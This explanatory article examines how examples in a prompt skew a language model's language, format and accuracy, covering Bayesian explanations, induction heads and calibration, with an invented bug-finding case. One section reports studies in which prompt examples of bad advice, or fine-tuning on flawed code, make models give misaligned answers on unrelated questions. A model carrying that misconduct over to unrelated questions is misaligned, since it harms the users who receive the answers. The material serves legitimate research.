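# How an example in a prompt skews a language model's language, style and accuracy

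## What an example in a prompt does, and how it can mislead

A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Besides an instruction, it often contains one or more examples. An example, which researchers also call a "demonstration", is a sample input together with the output its author wants for it. Examples are an easy way to convey a task, and they often improve the results. But they also have features that their author doesn't mean the model to copy. A sample bug report for a Java program shows what a good report looks like, but it is also about Java and one particular file, and is perhaps three lines long. If the model's later reports drift towards Java or that file, the example has skewed them, meaning that it has shifted the output towards a feature the user did not mean to prescribe.

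Skew is a change in a model's output in a direction set by the example. Prompt sensitivity is a wider term for any change in the output when the prompt changes but the task does not, such as when rewording an instruction raises or lowers the scores for no visible reason.

### How a model continues text

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude one token comes to about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary* (Anthropic is the company that makes Claude). At each step the model takes every token so far and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one:

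$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Software then draws one token, usually at random from among the most likely, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this step thousands of times for a long answer. The probabilities originally come from pretraining, which trains the model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. An example's tokens are part of $x_1, \dots, x_t$ like all the others, and any of them can raise or lower the probability of what follows.

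The effect is easy to see in code. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) wrote short prompts, each with one small function followed by a comment naming the language of the next function. After a Python function and the line `# language: python`, the likely next token is `def`, which opens a Python function. After the same function in Rust and the line `// language: rust`, it is `fn`. They scored each prompt from −1 to 1 by adding up the probabilities of tokens typical of the other language (Rust, C# or PHP) and subtracting the sum for Python's. The score had the expected sign for all ten models and all three of the other languages. In the five models without instruction training, the scores of the paired prompts differed by about 1.6 out of a possible 2.

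That is nearly a complete switch, but the function and the comment changed together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. The prompts also force the model to choose a language exactly where the gap is measured. On ordinary programs, where the next token was rarely a keyword that identifies the language, the same gap shrank to about 0.01.

Language confusion is output in a human or programming language other than the one the user wants. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) introduced the term for human languages and applied it to whole replies, single lines and single words in the wrong language. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at the points where a token from the wrong language was among the candidates for the next token. That token was the most likely candidate 56.74% of the time, but a token in the right language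 was among the top three 99.29% of the time. A fairly small influence may therefore be enough to determine which language the model uses.

To make a chatbot, developers train a pretrained model further on conversations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that records its source. The model takes only the assistant role, but developers can also insert assistant messages that it never wrote. They can give the model an example this way, by inserting a made-up request followed by a made-up ideal reply, or they can write the example into the instructions.

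Such instructions often sit in a system prompt, which is text that a product's operator puts before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's apps start every conversation with one to supply current information and encourage certain behaviours. An example in a system prompt therefore precedes every request the product receives, including kinds that the example's author didn't anticipate.

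An example doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), wherever it appears in the prompt. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* places a model's knowledge either in the weights or in the current context. In-context learning is a change in behaviour in response to the prompt, without a change to the weights. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, also generate text one token at a time, and all their written working comes after the example.

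### How examples became standard

Few-shot prompting became standard with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model. Until then, the usual way to get good performance on a task was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on thousands of examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put the examples in the prompt instead. They compared zero-shot prompting (an instruction and no examples), one-shot (an instruction and one example) and few-shot (as many examples as would fit in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100). Few-shot now mostly means a handful of examples, and many-shot means dozens to hundreds. The window rarely limits the number of examples any more, as the leading Claude models take up to a million tokens.

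Examples raised GPT-3's score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 64.3% right with no example to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The gains were smaller on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage. There GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no example, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several, on a measure of overlap with the reference answers. Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones. Examples hardly helped on some tasks, including ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

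Brown and colleagues, whose paper made examples in prompts standard, argued for a single example partly because it shows the form of the answer. They pointed out that a request for a table of world records in the 200 metres does not specify what the table should contain or how it should look, and that people, too, sometimes need an example to understand what is wanted. But the paper also noted that zero-shot prompting, which uses no examples, avoids most spurious correlations, the accidental regularities that a learner can mistake for the task. It left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

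In-context learning is now an everyday technique, but concern about misleading examples remains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, notes that examples help when they identify the right mechanism but can amplify the wrong cue when they are misleading or too narrow. A prompt with only one example gives the model about as narrow a set as possible.

### An invented case

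Suppose that a developer builds a bug-finding tool. (This case is an illustration and comes from no experiment.) The system prompt holds an instruction to find the bug in a file and report its location, followed by one example:

```
File: OrderService.java

class OrderService {
    int total(int[] prices) {
        int sum = 0;
        for (int i = 0; i <= prices.length; i++) {
            sum += prices[i];
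        }
        return sum;
    }
}

Report
file: OrderService.java
class: OrderService
method: total
bug: the loop reads one element past the end of the array
```

A user then submits a Python script with no classes:

```
File: collect.py

def add_name(name, names=[]):
    names.append(name)
    return names

print(add_name("Ada"))
print(add_name("Grace"))
```

The script has a real bug. Python creates the default list once, when it runs the function definition, and later calls share it, so the second line of output shows both names instead of just Grace. Java has no default arguments, so it can't have quite the same bug. A good report would identify the file as `collect.py` and the function as `add_name`, leave out the class, and explain the shared list.

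The crudest error is copying content from the example. For instance, the report names the file `OrderService.java`, which is in the example but not in the user's project. This is embarrassing but easy to catch, since a few lines of code can check the file name against the files the user sent.

With wrong form, the tool puts content from the Python script into the example's format. It fills in `class: Collect`, a class that does not exist, or describes the function in Java syntax as `List<String> addName(String name)`. Its diagnosis may still be correct. Whether including a class field is a mistake depends on what the developer intended. OpenAI notes that some developers feed the model's output into another application, which typically needs a precise format. If that application crashes without a class field, the developer meant to require one, and the right entry is `class: none`, not an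 invented class.

A narrowed task is harder to notice. Here the tool looks only for the sort of bug that turns up in Java, such as loops that run too far or references to missing objects, finds none, and reports that the script is clean. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) offers a partial real-world parallel. It tested how well models found buggy lines in Java programs when given zero to three examples. Several models gave more consistent answers with examples, and the paper suggests that examples "may constrain the model's localization pattern". The constraint seems mostly harmless in those tests, because examples tended to help models find more of the faulty lines in Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real projects. But the programs were all in Java, so the tests don't show how the same constraint would affect a check of a Python script.

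Finally, an example can make the answer less accurate while its form stays right. The report has the right format, with `collect.py`, `add_name` and no class, but it wrongly blames the bug on `append`, claiming that the function returns nothing. *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Hannan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in three models that answered yes or no to whether a program contained a security flaw. One method filled the prompt with programs that the model had consistently misjudged, in the hope that it would learn from its mistakes. The method tended to push the answers towards "yes". A format check would not have caught this bias, because "yes" is a valid answer.

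A narrowed task and a general loss of accuracy can look the same in a single report, because both lead to a missed bug. To tell them apart, many scripts must each be run once with the Java example and once with no example. The extra misses with the example should be mostly bugs that have no Java counterpart if the example narrows the task, and bugs of both kinds if it lowers accuracy generally. The run without an example is needed because a weak model might overlook the shared list whatever the prompt contains.

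### Two senses of out-of-distribution

"Out-of-distribution" means "unlike a reference set of data", so calling the Python script out-of-distribution for this tool is of little use without saying which set. The script is unlike one of the two obvious reference sets but not the other.

Python is one of the most common programming languages in training data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) breaks down 104 billion tokens of code that its team filtered from the pretraining corpus of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models. Python had the largest share of the 14 languages, at 23.5%, followed by Java at 18.0%. Models also tend to choose Python. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, all from before 2025, to start projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform.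 The prompts did not name a language. The models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust. Kumar and colleagues think the abundance of Python in training data is the most likely cause of this default.

The same script is a mismatched input here, because the prompt's only example is in Java. A mismatched input is one that differs from the prompt's examples in language, format or subject, however common it was in training. Mismatches also occur when a coding agent's prompt has Python examples and the user's project is in another language. An input can also match the prompt but be rare in training, such as a Lua script that follows a Lua example, since Lua made up 0.5% of the Nemotron code. If a model fails on that script, it may know too little Lua, and the obvious fix is to train it on more Lua. A model that handles Python well until a Java example appears already knows enough Python,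 so its failure has a different cause.

Research papers use "out of distribution" in more than one way. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) applies it to whole tasks, judged against the training data, and tests whether a model trained on one part of a space of tasks can handle tasks from outside that part. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) applies it to the text of the examples, judged against the task's own data. It replaced the examples' inputs with random sentences from an outside collection, but kept the input the model had to answer normal.

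A prompt may be unusual by the standard of training even if each of its parts is familiar. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, distinguish between words that are common in training and words that training paired with the intended task. Their example is a speaker of Indian English who writes "revert" to mean "reply". The word is common in coding data, where it mostly means "undo", but it may never have appeared there with the task of drafting a reply. Something similar could be true of the bug-finding tool. Python scripts are common in training and so, presumably, are reports of Java bugs, but a Java bug report followed directly by a Python script may be rare.

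### Three candidate explanations

There are three compatible explanations for why a model takes more from an example than its author meant. The first is that the model uses the example to infer what the user wants, so a Java example suggests a Java task. The second is that the model tends to continue sequences that have already occurred in the text, so it repeats the example's names and layout whether or not they fit. The third is that the example mostly fixes what inputs and answers look like, while the ability to do the task comes from training.

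## First explanation: the model infers what the user wants

The instruction in the bug-finding tool's prompt is to find the bug in a file, and it does not name a language. A new employee given that instruction and the same Java report might reasonably conclude that the job was about Java, because nothing else in the prompt indicates which files to expect. On this explanation, the model does much the same, and the skew comes mostly from the prompt, which omits something the developer had in mind. Ignoring the example would generally be a poor policy, since people often use examples to show what they want.

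Here, "infers" means only that the model's output probabilities change roughly as they would if someone had weighed the possible readings of the prompt with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. This can happen without the model forming any thought about its user.

### A formula for learning from examples

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They start from pretraining. A short biography on Wikipedia tends to go from name to nationality to occupation, so a model can predict its next words better if the first sentences have already revealed what kind of text it is. They call this hidden kind a concept. Examples in a prompt can reveal a concept in the same way. After a line saying that Albert Einstein was German and another saying that Mahatma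 Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". The formula is:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int_{\text{concept}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The left side is the probability of some output after the whole prompt, which includes the examples and the new input. On the right, $p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})$ is the probability of that output if the concept were certain, and $p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$ is the weight that the concept deserves in light of the prompt. The integral sign and $d(\text{concept})$ mean that the products are added up over all concepts. With a short list of concepts, this is an ordinary weighted average. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

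$$p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\text{prompt} \mid \text{concept})\; p(\text{concept})$$

Here $p(\text{concept})$ is the prior, the concept's weight before the prompt. In this explanation, the prior comes from pretraining. The likelihood, $p(\text{prompt} \mid \text{concept})$, is how probable the prompt would be if that concept were correct. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the weights still need scaling to add up to 1.

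Xie and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, the right concept ends up with all the weight as examples accumulate. Their proof covers a simplified kind of text, in which a chain of hidden states produces the tokens and the concept sets the odds of moving between states. The evidence inside each example must also outweigh the disturbance from the prompt's odd format, since no real biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Every token in an example counts as evidence, including those in the input, and longer examples reduce the error. So in the bug-finding tool's prompt, the braces and the `int[]` of the Java class are evidence about the task, even if the developer only cared about the four-line report underneath.

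To check the theory, they trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The models did not learn from examples when the training text contained a single concept, or when the prompts used concepts absent from training. These results are good evidence for the mechanism in artificial data designed to fit the theory. Real pretraining text doesn't come with a list of concepts, so nobody can look up the prior probability of a concept such as "this tool is for Java only".

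### What one Java example is worth

Invented numbers can still show how strong the effect might be. Suppose that the tool is either for Java only, with a prior of 0.1, or for any language, with a prior of 0.9. If it is for any language, a random example is in Java one time in five. If it is for Java only, the example is certain to be in Java. One Java example then gives "Java only" a weight of

$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.1}{0.28} \approx 0.36$$

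A second and a third Java example each multiply the 0.9 term by 0.2 again. The last column below gives the average of the two concepts' predictions for the next file, calculated with the first formula.

| Java examples in the prompt | Weight of "Java only" | Probability that the next file is Java |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Three examples turn an unlikely reading into a near certainty. A single Python example among them brings the weight of "Java only" to zero, because a Java-only tool would never have one. (This is the reasoning behind varied examples as a remedy.)

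The calculation depends heavily on how the author chose the example. The factor of 0.2 assumes a random draw from the languages that the tool serves, but many developers paste whatever file they have open. If the author would have pasted a Java example in either case, its likelihood is 1 under both readings and the weight of "Java only" stays at 0.1. You can't tell from the prompt which kind of author wrote it. Suppose that half of all authors choose at random and half would paste Java regardless. One Java example then raises the weight only to 0.16, and more Java examples can't raise it above about 0.18. So there is a strong case that skew is a reasonable inference only if authors choose their examples with some care.

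People learning a concept from examples narrow their guesses in much the same way. Psychologists call the underlying rule the size principle: among the hypotheses that fit the examples, the smaller ones gain more support. If someone draws $n$ examples at random from a hypothesis $h$ that covers $|h|$ cases, the likelihood is

$$p(\text{examples} \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^{n}}$$

Suppose a hidden rule picks out some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. All four fit both "even numbers" and "powers of two". The range has 50 even numbers but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so the examples favour "powers of two" by a factor of $(50/6)^4$, or nearly 5,000. Most people would guess powers of two as well. Four even numbers drawn at random would be very unlikely to all be powers of two. In the Java calculation, "any language" is likewise five times as large as "Java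 only". For people too, the principle fails when the examples were not drawn from the rule.

### The input is evidence too

Applying this to a mismatched input raises a problem. The user's Python script is part of the prompt, and a Python script has zero probability if the tool is for Java only. Bayes' rule therefore eliminates "Java only" before the model writes the first word of its report, however many Java examples came first. Taken strictly, the calculation predicts no skew from this reading when the input doesn't match the examples, which is the case that matters here.

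One way to avoid this problem is to allow for users' mistakes. Suppose that 1% of the files sent to a Java-only tool are in Python, compared with 20% of those sent to a tool for any language. After the Python script, "Java only" has a weight of 0.03 if there was one Java example and 0.41 if there were three. A model that followed these numbers would recover easily from one example but might well treat the script as a stray Java file after three.

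This explanation works better if the model's inferences are about the report. From the Java example, the model could infer that every report has a class field, or that it should look for loops that run too far, and a Python script contradicts neither. Such inferences can explain why the tool fills in a class for a script that has none, or why it misses a kind of bug that doesn't occur in Java.

A report that names `OrderService.java` is much harder to explain this way, since no sensible reading of the prompt has the user asking about a file they never sent. A wrong diagnosis in the right format is also hard to explain, because no user wants one. Inference could produce it only indirectly, if something in the example made a careless writer more probable.

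### Examples as evidence about who is speaking

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a pretrained model as something like an author who can write many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict what a model will learn from a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that input, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Their evidence is mostly about training, but they note that a prompt can have some of the same effects. Before developers relied on further training, they could make a rudimentary assistant by giving a pretrained model fourteen sample conversations in its prompt.

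An explicit request changes what an answer shows about its writer. Training a model to slip security flaws into code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This broad misbehaviour doesn't appear when the training prompts openly ask for flawed code. Marks and colleagues explain that supplying flawed code on request is just following instructions, so it is little evidence of character. The same reasoning applies to the developer who would have pasted Java anyway. If a text is about equally likely under two hypotheses, it doesn't help decide between them.

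Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested how closely examples of a persona follow Bayes' rule. Their prompts contained up to 128 answered questions about whether the speaker would say a given statement, with the answers matching a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They wrote the rule in terms of log odds:

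$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

Here $c$ is the target persona, $c'$ is everything else, and $x$ is the set of examples. The first term on the right does not depend on the examples. The second grows as examples are added, by $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ per example in the Java calculation. Steady growth in log odds gives an S-shaped curve in probability, so the behaviour should change slowly, then suddenly, then level off.

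Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, behaved this way. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 on held-out data, averaged over five personas. The fit is impressive, but Bigelow and colleagues first fitted the curve to the model's behaviour, and the held-out cases differed in the strength of steering (a direct change to the model's internal activity) rather than in the persona. The result supports the shape of the curve but doesn't show that the model gives each example the right weight. The evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, whereas independent examples would count in full. Giving each example less weight would be sensible if they probably came from one source, as with the developer who pastes three files from the same project.

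The test questions in that experiment were about the persona itself. Skew is more worrying if narrow examples also change answers on other subjects. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Afonin and colleagues found such an effect from examples in a prompt and explain it as a conflict between safety and following the context. To study the cause, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of bad advice, about either money or extreme sports, and asked it 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. They presented the same advice either as earlier answers for the model to continue from or as documents to consult.

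Presenting the advice as earlier answers raised the rate of misaligned replies by 30.0 percentage points for advice about money and 31.6 for advice about sports. When the advice appeared in documents instead, the rate stayed below 1%. Some of the 64 questions touched on money or danger, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 35 that did not. On these, the money examples led to misaligned replies 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the documents. Examples that merely stated false beliefs also produced a gap (16.4 points on the full set), so the examples did not have to be dangerous to affect unrelated answers.

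Further variations fit the inference account well. Text in question-and-answer form had no effect when a label described it as negative examples or as somebody else's cases. A habit of continuing text would not obviously explain this, since the label doesn't change the text itself. Adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate from 0% to 68.0% for the documents and from 3.9% to 52.3% for a log of earlier answers. These increases are weaker evidence, because a model following an instruction to imitate bad advice doesn't need to infer what the user wants.

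Not all models show the effect. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of 10.9 points for money, but several other leading and open models showed none. If these models all infer something from the examples, they must start from very different priors, or their training must make some conclusions hard to reach.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation, at least for fine-tuning. They trained models on narrow sets of bad answers and tested them on 822 varied prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, as measured by the original model's internal activity, the worse the answer. The rank correlation between distance and misconduct averaged −0.73 across twelve settings. Models that were only prompted to act as a bad character showed no such trend. Changing only the format, from advice to code or from code to advice, cut misconduct by 52.5%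 on average.

Misconduct fades as questions get further from the topic of the examples, which counts against a wholesale switch from one character to another. It is less of a problem for Bayesian inference in general, which can average over hypotheses of different breadth. "Gives bad advice about money" covers only questions about money, "gives bad advice" covers more, and "means harm" covers nearly everything. Only "means harm" covers a question about philosophy, so averaging over the three should produce less misconduct there than on a question about loans.

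### The trouble with order

Bayes' rule makes one prediction that is easy to test. If the examples are independent, their joint likelihood is a product,

$$p(x_1, x_2 \mid \text{concept}) = p(x_1 \mid \text{concept})\, p(x_2 \mid \text{concept})$$

and a product is the same in any order. Shuffling the examples should therefore leave the model's answer alone.

In early models, accuracy could depend heavily on the order of the examples. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four labelled film reviews on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, the same as guessing. No good order worked for every model. One that scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 scored 51.6% on the next size down. The bad orders mostly made the model favour one label heavily, and one known cause is a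 bias towards the last example's label. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks. The largest GPT-3's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points on film reviews, but 7.3 points on a test of telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

These are old models, but the problem persists. *Order Matters* (2025) compared the effects of ordering and choosing examples, and found that order still had a significant effect and that universally good orders were hard to identify.

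Sensitivity to the order of examples rules out exact Bayesian inference but not a rough version of it. The toy models of Xie and colleagues are also sensitive to order, even though their training text came from exactly the process that the theory describes. When the researchers shuffled sets of four examples, accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set. Their theorem assumes a model that fits its training text perfectly, and a real model fits it only approximately.

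Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, pressed the objection further. They tested the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

In words, after $n$ observations, the prediction for the next one must equal the prediction for the one $k$ steps ahead. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin tosses and then generates more tosses itself. These invented tosses contain no new information about the coin, so on average they should not change the model's predictions.

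Falck and colleagues ran this test with 50 coin-like outcomes. When the models added 25 more, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they added 100, more fell outside it. The researchers also found violations in tests with bell-curve data and short patient records, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They chose small artificial datasets because the right answer is known, but this leaves open how much the violations matter in ordinary use.

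Two later papers took up that question. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models are not exactly Bayesian and measure how much worse this makes their predictions. They compared the predictions of Qwen2.5, another open model, with the ideal ones after 256 coin-like observations. The 7-billion-weight version needed 0.020 more bits per prediction than the ideal, and the 14-billion one needed 0.011 more, where a fair coin toss takes 1 bit to record. The predictions they scored included a 1% mixture of even odds to guard against extreme errors. They traced the sensitivity to order to the part of the model that encodes each token's position. The gap is small, but they measured it after 256 coin-like observations, and a prompt with a single example, such as one Java report, gives errors no chance to average out.

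Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. They point out that settling is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it. The early drift is more relevant to short prompts, although a model's repeated answers differ from a user's examples.

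Training also seems able to reduce sensitivity to order. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models on records of people's choices in psychology experiments, then shuffled the earlier trials in the prompt 50 times. The predictions hardly changed in a task of picking the odd one out, where the order of trials carries no information. They did change, as they should, in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer.

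Order effects provide little direct evidence about a prompt with one example, because there is nothing to reorder. A more direct test would keep the Java report fixed and vary the stated reason for choosing it, much as Liu and colleagues kept the bad advice fixed and varied its presentation. The experimenter could state in one prompt that the developer drew the example at random from all the files the tool handles, and in another that it was the file at hand. With the numbers above, the weight of "Java only" before any input should be 0.36 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. If the skew were the same in both, inference about what the user wants would be a poor explanation of it.

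## Second explanation: the model copies surface patterns

Copying readily explains why a report on `collect.py` would name `OrderService.java`, which is hard to explain by inference. Having the name in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat it, even if the model concludes nothing about the task. If copying is the cause, a note saying that the Java file was simply the one at hand would do little good, because the model could still copy the example's tokens.

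### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism for copying is the induction head. Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. At each token, an attention head gives weights to the tokens so far and brings information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that complete repeated sequences. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and suppose that each word is one token. The next word comes about like this:

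1. A head in an earlier layer has copied into each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "sat" therefore holds the information that "cat" came before.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head finds the earlier position whose record matches the current token, which is "sat".
3. The head raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

Once "sat" is in the text, the same steps favour "on", and this continues to the end of the sentence. In general, after [A][B] … [A], an induction head makes [B] more likely. The head stores no list of word pairs, so A and B can be any tokens. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by looking for this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens.

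The bug-finding tool's report begins with `file:`. Those characters appear only once earlier in the prompt, in the example's report, where they are followed by `OrderService.java`. A head that needs an exact match would make that name more likely. But Olsson and colleagues think that similar circuits also make looser matches, where the earlier tokens only resemble the current ones. The line `File: collect.py` above the user's script gives the right name, and a looser match would include it. So the same mechanism can produce either the error or the correct answer, depending on which match is stronger.

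Olsson and colleagues hypothesized more broadly that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In the models they studied, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using context. When a change to the architecture shifted one of these developments, the other shifted too. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledge that the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

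On at least one task, some models depend almost completely on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled all of these heads in three models while they predicted artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads at random had little effect. In artificial sequences, however, a model has little to base its predictions on except what followed the same token earlier.

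### Which heads make examples work

Most prompts with examples call for more than repeating a sequence. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that models handle these prompts mainly with another kind of head, the function vector head. These heads supply a function vector, which is a compact internal summary of a task, such as giving a word's opposite. Researchers can extract this vector from a model that has seen examples, then add it to a run without useful examples to make the model do the task. To find the heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a set of examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

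The researchers tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, using ten examples in each prompt. Some attention heads score fairly high both as induction heads and as function vector heads, so when the researchers disabled one kind, they spared the strongest heads of the other. In models above a billion weights, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size.

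Yin and Steinhardt disagree with Olsson and colleagues largely because the two teams measured different things. Olsson's team defined in-context learning as the improvement in next-token prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, while Yin and Steinhardt counted right answers after a set of examples. On the first measure, induction heads did matter more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models. Many function vector heads were also induction heads earlier in training.

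These results weaken the case that examples help through copying, but they are less informative about how examples mislead. Disabling induction heads made little difference to accuracy, when it should have raised it noticeably if those heads had caused many of the wrong answers in these tests. However, the tests asked for short answers, while a bug report repeats a layout over several lines, which gives an induction head much more to match.

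### Biases towards the examples' answers

Evidence that models copy from examples predates this work on heads. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found three biases in GPT-3 that explained much of why its accuracy varied so widely between prompts.

A model with majority label bias favours the answer that appears most often among the examples. In a factual recall test with four examples, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. When there is only one example, its answer is the majority. On DBPedia, a task of sorting texts into 14 topics, the same model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no example to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues traced drops like this to the model repeating the example's class. By contrast, one example raised the full-size GPT-3's accuracy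 on all six of their classification datasets, including from 22.0% to 79.3% on DBPedia.

Recency bias leads a model to favour answers that appear near the end of the prompt, and is one source of the order effects described earlier. When three of the four example reviews were positive but the last was negative, the smaller model answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time.

Common token bias is a model's tendency to favour words that were frequent in its pretraining data. GPT-3 chose the DBPedia topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", though the dataset has equal numbers of each. This bias exists even without an example in the prompt, but it can add to the skew that an example causes or hide it.

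Bayesian reasoning could justify the majority label bias, since mostly positive examples may mean that most inputs are positive too. But it can't justify answering "negative" nine times out of ten after three positive examples followed by one negative, unless the order of the examples carries information.

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the biases mostly shift all of a model's answers in the same direction, so they measured the shift and removed it. They kept the examples but replaced the real input with one that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would rate it as equally likely to be positive or negative. With one pair of examples, GPT-3 rated it 61.8% positive. Their correction, which they call contextual calibration, divides each answer's probability by its probability for the empty input. Scaled so that the results add up to 1, this is

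$$q_i = \frac{p_i / b_i}{\sum_j p_j / b_j}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ for the real input and $b_i$ is its probability for the empty one. (Zhao and colleagues convert the ratios to probabilities with a different function, but the same answer comes out on top.)

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 for an empty input, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review. Without correction, the answer is "positive". Dividing the review's probabilities by those for the empty input gives $0.6/0.7 \approx 0.86$ for "positive" and $0.4/0.3 \approx 1.33$ for "negative". Dividing each ratio by their sum, about 2.19, gives about 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes to "negative". The review lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.7 to 0.6, which is a reason to think that the review is negative.

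Calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points in some settings. On DBPedia with one example, it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 25.9% to 61.6%. But the method works best with a short list of possible answers. For free text, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token, because the rest of the answer mostly followed from it in their tasks, though it wouldn't in a bug report.

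Copying also happens when the answers don't come from a fixed list. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) defines a copying error as a wrong answer that is also the answer to one of the examples. In its illustration, a prompt gives 2 for New York and 1 for Lyon, then asks about Florida. The hidden rule is to count the vowels, so the right answer is 3, and 2 or 1 would be a copying error. When three small models were examined on lowercasing words, forming plurals and forming verbs ending in "-ing", most of their errors were copies. A model that answers with the plural of some other word from the prompt makes much the same mistake as a tool that reports `OrderService.java`.

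Ali and colleagues then used the vowel task to find the neurons (small units inside the model) that contributed most to copying, and set those neurons' weights to zero. This also improved accuracy on a range of other tasks, which suggests that one mechanism causes copying errors in many of them.

### Shortcuts from the example's input

An example can also lead a model to associate an answer with an irrelevant feature of the input. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, using prompts with four example reviews. They added a trigger to the examples with one label. The trigger was either a common word such as "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test reviews whose correct label was different. A model that judged the reviews by their meaning would ignore the trigger.

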